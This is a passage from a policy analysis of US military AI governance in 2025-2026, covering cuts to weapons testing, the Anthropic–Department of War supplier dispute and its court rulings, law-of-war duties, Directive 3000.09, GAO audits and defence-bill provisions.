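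The memorandum set deadlines for much of this work. Within 90 days, officials were to produce a policy for governing AI in national security systems and a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range. Standard testing methods were due within 120 days, by early October. Trump also ordered an update to DOD's directive on autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive has not covered decision-support systems.

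Commentators disagreed about what the memorandum meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from cautious governance to adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats it and an executive order from the same month as signs of a more careful approach. They disagree partly because they compare the memorandum with different policies. It is less cautious than the Biden-era policy it replaced, but it emphasizes testing more than Hegseth's January strategy did. It sets no minimum standard that a model must meet before use, so its effect depends heavily on the testing methods and on whether anyone has time to apply them.

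#### Cuts to the operational test office

DOD had already reduced the number of people available for independent testing. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic tests of new weapons and reports on whether they work. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff. He argued that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Defense News reports that his memo projected savings of $300 million a year.

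The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results of Hegseth's reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its tables add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Defense News gives the starting figure as 126. The testing office therefore kept about half of its posts if it started with 89, and little more than a third if it started with 126. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although the testing office added units for cyber and space.

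The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, and DOD had cancelled or merged others, so the drop does not mean that 92 programmes escaped scrutiny. But Defense News reported that by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track scheme for new weapons. Staff feared that the armed services could use the scheme to avoid certain tests.

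Staff also told GAO that they now oversaw more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts, and its audit covered weapons in general rather than AI. The findings are still worrying for AI, because specialists need to retest it after every significant update.

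Congress has tried to keep some testing in place. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team to assess AI models and develop a standard framework for doing so, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a requirement set by law. In a separate audit, GAO recommended involving testers when programmes first plan what to buy, testing repeatedly during development and getting continual feedback from users. DOD fully agreed with seven of the audit's 13 recommendations and partly with five. Earlier involvement would give testers time to prepare test cases before a new model arrives, which is probably the best way to make a 30-day deployment safe. But it would also add to the work of an office that has lost much of its staff.

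## What power AI suppliers hold over command systems

Testers can examine only the model that a supplier delivers. By then the supplier, a private company, has trained the model, decided which requests it should refuse and set the terms for its use. The supplier may later replace the model or stop supplying it. The company is outside the chain of command, but its decisions can change what a commander learns and which options a staff can offer.

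### Where a supplier's decisions reach a headquarters

Training influences every answer a model gives, in ways a commander can hardly see. Two models might summarise the same dozen reports on a walled compound, one beginning with the long crates that lorries delivered at night and the other with the families who arrive in the morning. Both summaries could be accurate, but they would probably leave a commander with different views of the site. This can happen without either company intending it, but some of the shaping is deliberate. According to the majority opinion of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

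A refusal is easier to notice, because the user doesn't get what they asked for. The cause may still be unclear, since a refusal can come from the model's training, a separate filter or an instruction that a contractor added. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version for national security users, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

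A supplier's usage terms may be written into the contract but not enforced by the software. Anthropic's terms for DOD prohibited certain uses, but the company could not block those uses through the software or see directly how DOD used the model. A commander would learn of such a prohibition only from someone who had read the contract.

| Supplier's influence | Possible effect | What the commander sees |
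| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A summary plays down a doubt | Almost nothing, unless the staff reads the reports or compares models |
| Refusals and defaults | The software won't draft a plan, or always drafts it one way | The refusal, but often not its cause; a default easily goes unnoticed |
| Usage terms | A lawyer advises that the contract forbids a task | Nothing on the screen |
| Updates | A new version flags fewer sites as doubtful | A version number, if the screen shows one |
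| Hosting | Whoever runs the servers slows or cuts off access | An outage, but not always who caused it |
| Access to logs | Investigators can't reconstruct an answer | Usually nothing until something goes wrong |
| Withdrawal of service | The staff loses a tool during a campaign | The loss, perhaps too late to prepare for it |

A supplier's power depends heavily on who runs the model. In the California case, DOD did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it only handed Claude over to DOD or a main contractor. After that, Anthropic could not read DOD's prompts, change the model or shut it down. DOD and the cloud providers tested each new version before approving it for operations. Anthropic therefore had influence through training, contract terms and the next version, but almost none over a model already in service. A company that answers military requests from its own servers would have much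 more influence, because it could change the model overnight and control the logs.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a slower influence, in which staff and buyers adapt to what the main supplier's model will and won't do. For example, if a model always declines to estimate civilian casualties, planners may gradually stop asking for estimates, and the requests they no longer make would not appear in any log.

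### The dispute between Anthropic and DOD

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic was the first developer of frontier models, the most capable kind, to put them on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). By January 2026, its terms for DOD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". DOD granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with these limits in place, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

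The argument began that autumn, when DOD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. DOD told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also repeatedly offered to help DOD move to another supplier. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every DOD contract for AI services.

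Michael also worried that DOD would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to either prohibition, as he said the company's leaders had told him in December. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Before DOD acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The court record does not show what had concerned the executive.

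On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that DOD had many other vendors and that none would hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets DOD exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. In his statement, he agreed that DOD, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that the technology could not safely support some uses.

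The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as DOD six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Iran campaign began a day later, and Central Command used Claude in it through Maven, even though DOD was removing the model as a security risk.

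The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of DOD contracts. That morning, Michael had emailed him "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

DOD found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement as DOD's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and on 1 May DOD announced a wider set of agreements. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all for "lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) says the deals followed the contract dispute.

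#### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She found that DOD had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access models already in use. DOD also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that DOD could choose its suppliers, but ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

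In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the second law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing DOD's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The law did not require a bad motive, and the exclusion depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by CCIA, a trade association that had backed the company in court.

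The two courts' views of Anthropic's technical power are compatible. Lin was right that the company could not access a deployed model. But DOD will want newer models, and Anthropic trains each one. The appeals judges relied on this when they wrote, as Bot Mutiny reports, that DOD could not use AI systems that remain "trapped in amber". However, DOD can test a new version before accepting it, and Lin noted that DOD never explained in its evidence why such tests would miss a problem.

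The courts disagreed more directly about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI limits since its founding, but DOD had acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin answered the same argument by noting that DOD had accepted the limits for two years and called the company a risk only once the dispute became public. DOD's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

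The exclusion under the second law still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

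### Whether suppliers should set limits

The case for treating a supplier's limits as a useful check has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes some harmful uses practical that legislators did not foresee, so existing law may allow them.
2. Legislatures and courts are slow to close such gaps.
3. Developers know things about their models' failures that customers may not.
4. A developer can put a limit into a contract straight away.
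5. Supplier limits can therefore prevent serious harm while the law catches up.

Anthropic's position on surveillance is based mainly on a gap in the law. For example, officials might lawfully buy scattered records of where people go and what they spend money on, and AI could assemble them into a profile of every resident. Anthropic's position on autonomous warfare is based on what it knows about Claude's failures.

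The best reply is that developers do know their models' weaknesses, but this knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how the military uses the models. An engineer who knows how much weight a bridge can bear should tell the commander, who may still have to send tanks across it. The limits a company sets also depend on its owners, finances and competitors. DOD announced its agreements with eight other companies nine weeks after Hegseth's deadline, so Anthropic's refusal did little to prevent the uses the company opposed. Even while its limits were in force, Anthropic could not check whether DOD kept to them.

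The refusal made the disagreement public, which may have been its main value as a check. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a limit that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially purchased personal data. DOD was therefore willing to accept some written limits from a supplier, but it is less clear how far this one goes beyond existing law.

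The opposing case starts from democratic accountability:

1. People who answer to the public should decide how a democracy's armed forces fight.
2. Those people already have to obey the law, and courts and legislators can hold them to it.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful use narrows their choices, though nobody elected it.
4. A force can't quickly replace a model on which its command system depends, so a refusal may work as a veto in the middle of a war.
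5. Suppliers should therefore accept every lawful use or stay out of command systems.

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting DOD in the appeal. AFPI's Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The Iran campaign lends weight to the premise that such a company is hard to replace, because DOD had ordered Claude's removal but still needed months to carry it out.

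A strong reply is that a supplier that declines to sell something for a particular purpose does not forbid that purpose. DOD can buy another model or give the work to people, and Hegseth said the department had plenty of vendors. Anthropic had also stated its limits openly. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "honest and upfront enforcement" of such restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label. A supplier in that position might hesitate to report that its model is unsafe for some task, and DOD would then lose information it needs.

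Much of this disagreement becomes manageable if the parties settle the limits early. When a contract rules out a task months before an operation, planners can assign it to another model or do it by hand. A limit that first comes up during the operation is much harder to defend, even if the company's concern is sound. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, calling a company for permission would have been bad for both sides, because a commander might have minutes to decide and the person answering the phone would know little about the battle. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its two prohibitions.

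### Keeping control of the rules

Wei and Shu say a state should protect its *decision sovereignty*, meaning its control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, when versions change, what the system may refuse, what the logs record and who gives final approval. A state can lack decision sovereignty even with a commander in the loop, if a supplier has effectively determined the options on the commander's screen.

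One design puts state-owned software between the commercial models and the commander. The software labels incoming reports by source and sends a request to one or more models, which return answers in a common format. It then checks each answer against the state's own rules, such as a requirement that a lawyer review any target near a school. An authorised person makes the decision, and a log records the model, its version, the rules that applied and what the person did. If the state changes supplier, the rule about schools stays in place.

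The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. It also promotes the Energetic Paradigm, a proprietary framework whose inner workings are secret, so readers can judge the general design but not the product. The design is sensible and would reduce a supplier's power over refusals, updates and withdrawal. It does less to limit the supplier's power over training because, for example, a rule about schools cannot work if the model's summary leaves out the school. For important cases, the state's software could send the same reports to two models and show the analyst where their summaries differ.

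Automatic switching between models could also hide a useful warning. Suppose one model refuses to draft a strike plan because the coordinates appear to match a hospital, and the software passes the request to a second model, which complies. The analyst would see a finished plan and no sign of the refusal. The software should keep the refusal and any reason given for it attached to the case, even if a person then decides to use another model.

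Contracts can provide many of the safeguards that software can't. A supplier could agree to announce every new version, describe changes to its training and refusals, and keep the old version available while testers examine the new one. DOD should own the logs and have the right to question the supplier's engineers after a serious error. It also needs a minimum notice period for withdrawal that is long enough to bring a replacement into service. Trump's June memorandum already requires government approval for material changes, but a contract has to define "material". A change that only shortens a model's summaries may look trivial to the supplier but remove the doubts that a commander needs to see.

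Audit rights have limits too. Testers can find that a new version refuses more requests or misses more launchers, but even the supplier may be unable to explain why. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason to test Claude thoroughly, and an equally good reason to test the models that replaced it.

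### Several suppliers, and the cost of testing them

DOD presented its eight supplier agreements as protection against dependence on one vendor, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Having more suppliers should make the withdrawal of any one less damaging, but the eight are not interchangeable. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are large cloud providers and NVIDIA is primarily a chip company, so some of them may depend on one another rather than be able to replace one another. If two models run in one data centre, a fault there can disable both.

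Having many suppliers also makes it easier for a military to ignore any one supplier's objections. This is good for those who fear that a company could veto military decisions, but bad for those who value supplier limits as a check. If every contract permits any lawful use, a military can buy software from eight companies without facing any extra restraint.

Quick replacement can undermine testing, because test results from one model are weak evidence about another. Suppose a headquarters uses AI for ten tasks and wants all eight suppliers' models ready for each, 80 combinations in all. If each trial with a working staff takes two days, one team would need 160 days, and by then many of the models would be out of date. DOD's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release makes such testing harder.

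The staff also has to learn each new model's weaknesses. Analysts who know that their current detector mistakes greenhouses for hangars will check for greenhouses. Its replacement may identify greenhouses correctly but mistake grain silos for missile launchers, and for the first few weeks analysts won't know to check for silos.

A force can avoid most of this by preparing one backup model for each task instead of seven. Ten tasks with two models each make 20 combinations, which would take 40 days of staff trials. If only three tasks could lead directly to a strike, the team could test those first, in 12 days. The backup could then process a sample of real cases each week without anyone acting on its answers, so testers would notice if its performance changed.

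Wei and Shu propose testing whether a force depends too much on one company by asking if the mission could continue should that supplier change its policy, withdraw its service or fail certification. A headquarters could include this test in its exercises for working without AI by switching off only its main model and seeing how much of the work the backup can take over.

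## Legal duties and oversight from outside the chain of command

The law of war applies to the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whichever company's model their headquarters uses. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) explains that commanders, states and sometimes individual soldiers remain responsible for what they do with AI. But it may be hard to establish who failed, because one bad strike can involve an old database entry, a misleading summary and a hurried approval. Outside bodies can help only if they see enough of the process to work out what happened and have some power to change that process.

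### Duties that AI does not remove

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, though it accepts many of the same rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

*Distinction* requires armed forces always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*. If there is doubt about whether a building that civilians normally use has a military purpose, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it doesn't. A confidence score of 70% would not settle the matter for the farming compound with the long crates, because the commander has to decide what the compound is for, and the score might describe only how closely the crates resemble rocket crates.

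*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate that a strike would kill eight people, but a person has to judge whether that harm is excessive because software cannot convert deaths and destroyed rockets into the same unit.

The duty to take *precautions* includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be unlawful. AI may make this duty more demanding, because "feasible" means what is practicable at the time. A commander short of time could reasonably skip searching a week of footage for children if the search would take an analyst two days, but skipping it would be much harder to justify if software could do it in a minute.

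Courts judge these decisions by what a *reasonable commander* would have done with the information available at the time. The standard protects a commander who was honestly deceived, but not one who ignored an obvious way to find out more. Suppose an AI summary describes the compound as a rocket store and omits the families arriving on bicycles. Whether the commander was right to rely on it would depend on how well such summaries had performed before, what the commander knew of their weaknesses, and whether there was time to open the footage. Test results and logs could therefore become legal evidence.

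*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A model cannot commit a crime, and an analyst who relies on its wrong output in good faith usually hasn't committed one either, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Commanders are still liable for their own decisions, such as continuing to order strikes in orchards based on a detector that they know is wrong there 40% of the time. The state is also responsible for its forces' unlawful attacks, even if no court convicts anyone.

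### Do weapons reviews cover decision support?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a new missile, lawyers would look at the design, the test results and the intended use. If the missile is not accurate enough to hit a military target, they should discover this before any unit receives it.

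The article does not mention software. On a narrow reading, a tool that nominates targets is not a weapon because it destroys nothing. Staffs have always used maps and databases without a weapons review, and requiring one for everything that informs an attack would mean reviewing even weather forecasts. On a broader reading, "means or method" must cover something beyond weapons themselves, and software that influences whom a force attacks is part of its method of attacking.

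The broader reading is more convincing for a tool such as Maven, but it needs a limit. A sensible test is whether staff normally act on the output without checking the facts independently. By that test, a detector would need a review if its nominations reach the target list after an analyst has watched only a twenty-second clip, while software that condenses supply reports would not.

Even a mandatory review would be a modest check. Lawyers can assess only the uses they expect, and they would have to repeat the review after any update that changed how the tool identifies targets. States review their own weapons, they need not publish the reviews, and no international body verifies the results. Article 36 does not bind the United States, although DOD policy requires a legal review of weapons.

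### What Directive 3000.09 requires

DOD Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. The word "appropriate" has never had a clear definition, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

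The directive also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Unless an exemption applies, a group of senior officials that includes the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before units receive it. Some supervised defences against missile attack are exempt from this review, because a crew could lose its ship while waiting for a person to approve each shot.

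A tool that only recommends targets usually falls outside these rules. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and software that lists buildings for a colonel to approve does not engage them. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which could include the same software if it were built into a missile launcher, but not if it ran on a headquarters server. A drone that selects and attacks a truck on its own may therefore need approval from some of DOD's most senior officials, but a program that proposes 500 trucks for attack does not need that approval, even though one fault in it could kill far more people.

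DOD first published the directive in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered another update. Under section 1061 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026, DOD must tell the congressional defence committees when it waives the directive, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Congress will learn nothing from these reports about software that recommends targets, because the directive doesn't cover that software and DOD needs no waiver to use it.

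### GAO's audit of Responsible AI

DOD's broader Responsible AI policy covers decision support as well as weapons. DOD issued it in 2021 to put into practice the ethical principles for AI it had adopted in 2020. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The chief digital and AI office provides central guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out.

On 14 October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on how well this was working, after a two-year audit requested by a Senate committee. GAO examined DOD's guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed ten organisations: the five armed services under DOD, three agencies that handle intelligence or weapons threats, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or AI agents.

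DOD officials told GAO that they knew of 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The true number is probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and the officials were still seeking more information. Other federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but DOD is exempt, as GAO noted in separate work on generative AI. The count is also a poor measure of risk, because a chatbot that drafts letters and a system that identifies targets could each be one use.

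#### The council and the empty posts

The Responsible AI Working Council, the permanent forum where DOD organisations share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). During the gap, four organisations had problems that they thought collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing.

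GAO did not trace any operational failure to the missed meetings, and the council mainly coordinates work rather than approving systems. The gap still matters because organisations make similar mistakes. If one service learns that a detector mistakes greenhouses for hangars, the others should not have to rediscover this. The council has met again since August 2025 but still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, so GAO warned that it could lapse again.

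The AI office's Responsible AI division was also short of staff. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but only three were filled by February 2026. Officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Oliverio (2026) reported the same figures in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. In April 2026, four years into the plan, 29 of its 64 tasks were unfinished.

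#### What the survey found

The survey ran from June to August 2025, and GAO updated its summaries of the ten uses through March 2026.

| Question about the selected use of AI | Answers from ten organisations |
| --- | --- |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had set one up or begun to |
| Does guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |
| Do any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
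| Will anyone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |

Organisations had made more progress on setting up committees than on finding faults. The three that did not know about monitoring are a particular concern, because drift is hard to detect even when a team rechecks cases every day. The Marine Corps said it could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force said it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

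The survey shows that basic safeguards could be missing or unknown even in examples that organisations selected and described to auditors. It does not show how common such gaps are across DOD, because the ten uses are fewer than 3% of the 378 and GAO did not choose them to be representative. The answers also came from the organisations themselves and are hard to interpret. An organisation that answers "yes" to monitoring might do it badly, and one that has identified no risks might have a harmless system.

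GAO recommended that DOD give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. DOD agreed to both in an email, but GAO set no completion date and still lists them as open. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. In one of these, GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying DOD's AI workforce. DOD partly agreed and produced a plan in August 2024, but had sent no further information by September 2025, according to GAO.

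Filling all ten posts might not restore the original policy. According to the audit, Hegseth's January 2026 strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. That definition covers who sets the limits but does not help an analyst find out whether a model is reliable, which was a large part of the original policy's purpose.

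### The AI office's move down the hierarchy

In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made the chief digital and AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the change "an effective demotion".

Feinberg argued in his memo that the move would unify AI strategy and development, bring research closer to operations and speed up delivery. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led an earlier version of the office, thought it would signal to the force that AI was not a priority. The speed with which DOD has since expanded Maven and signed agreements with AI companies does not support that prediction.

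The stronger concern is independence. The AI office is primarily responsible for policy oversight of AI, and it now reports to the under secretary who set up the Barrier Removal Board and whose job includes delivering AI quickly. If the office wants to delay a system, it may have to persuade the under secretary before the deputy secretary hears about the problem.

But some of the office's difficulties began before the move. The council stopped meeting months earlier and resumed in the same month as the move. The department's inspector general, DoD OIG, had already found that the office was overdue in producing an AI policy and a plan to implement its strategy, which left its responsibilities unclear and caused confusion with DOD's chief information office. Moving the office back up would give it better access to senior leaders, but it would still need to write its policies and fill its posts.

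Congress could order such a move. It did so for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, after officials complained that reporting to the same under secretary had reduced its influence. The law now requires the unit's director to report directly to the defense secretary.

### What outside bodies can see, compel and stop

Four kinds of body can examine a command system without taking orders from the commander who uses it. The inspector general is part of DOD, but the law protects its independence. In the United States, the powers of the four differ as follows.

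| Body | What it can see | What it can compel | What it can stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general | Most DOD records, including classified ones | Records from DOD and, by subpoena, from contractors | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations |
| Congress, with GAO as its auditor | Audits, reports and classified briefings | Testimony, documents and regular reports | Programmes and spending, by passing a law |
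| Courts | Evidence in a case, some of it sealed | Documents and testimony from the parties and others | A particular act, if the court agrees to decide the case |
| Press and independent investigators | Leaks, court filings, witnesses and satellite images | Nothing | Nothing directly, though publicity can make others act |

The Defense Department's inspector general has the best access but cannot order a headquarters to switch off a model. The defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence on national security grounds, but then has to tell Congress. The public may see only part of the result. For example, the inspector general published its evaluation of the department's AI office in redacted form.

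*Congress* has the most power to stop a military activity because it controls the money. For example, the 2026 defence law limits funds for DOD's programme to connect command and control across the services until the secretary provides a framework for measuring its progress. Existing laws can also protect a check that an administration wants to remove. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the Trump administration sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training to reduce civilian casualties, but needed Congress to change the law first. But the law did not stop DOD from cutting resources for civilian protection.

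Legislators who receive a classified briefing usually cannot discuss it in public, and few have staff who could tell whether a 95% accuracy figure applies to the conditions in which a unit is fighting. At a public hearing, outside experts can respond to officials' claims, but these experts may know less about the system than the officials do.

*Courts* can order the government to stop an action, but judges are reluctant to review military decisions. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit refused to hear claims from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998, reasoning that the decision to attack was for the political branches to judge. Anthropic's lawsuits got further because they concerned how the government treated a supplier. A family whose house was destroyed in an attack recommended by Anthropic's model would find it much harder to get a court to hear their claim.

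Lawsuits can still make facts public. In June 2026, DOD's AI chief submitted a sworn statement in a case against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Just Security, the statement described how a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to work in Maven that supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war. DOD had no obligation to report this publicly.

The *press and independent investigators* cannot compel anyone to answer, but they can talk to people whom official inquiries overlook. Human Rights Watch (2026) has documented Israel's use of automated tools in Gaza and assessed the risks to civilians. Publicity can come too late to affect an operation. Only in March 2026 did a book reveal that the US military had used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

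DOD has good reason to keep secret the conditions in which its detector fails, because an enemy would use those conditions to hide its launchers. A small outside team with security clearances could still inspect the logs, test the detector and publish only whether DOD had corrected the faults the team found.

### What Congress has enacted

The defence law for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many speed up adoption, while others require standards and policies, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. The most relevant to command systems are in Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026):

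- Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models and write a framework covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles.
- Section 1512 requires a security policy for all AI that DOD uses, including protection against false training data and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.
- Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI.
- Section 1532 bans DeepSeek and other AI from covered countries, including China and Russia, with some exceptions.
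- Section 1507 prevents the secretary from eliminating certain teams that test systems by simulating cyberattacks, unless DOD gives Congress a specified certification.

Section 1533 matters most here because it covers AI models in general, including those that recommend targets. However, its framework is not due until June 2027, and the law does not require DOD to list prohibited uses, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes. By June 2027, DOD could have deployed many generations of models under its 30-day target.

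### The 2027 defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 NDAA on 4 June 2026, after debates that included the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June.

The House version deals more directly with the gap in Directive 3000.09. It would make DOD extend its policy to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The policy would have to set requirements, in proportion to the risk, for testing, human involvement, audits and rapid rechecking. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big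 change". The main weakness is that DOD would write the requirements itself and could make them easy to meet.

The Senate version puts more detail into the law. Section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, and requires that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly added a provision on this principle, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). People must be able to supervise the system, intervene, stop it and understand the context in which it operates. DOD would have to keep records of target selection and a database of failures and near misses.

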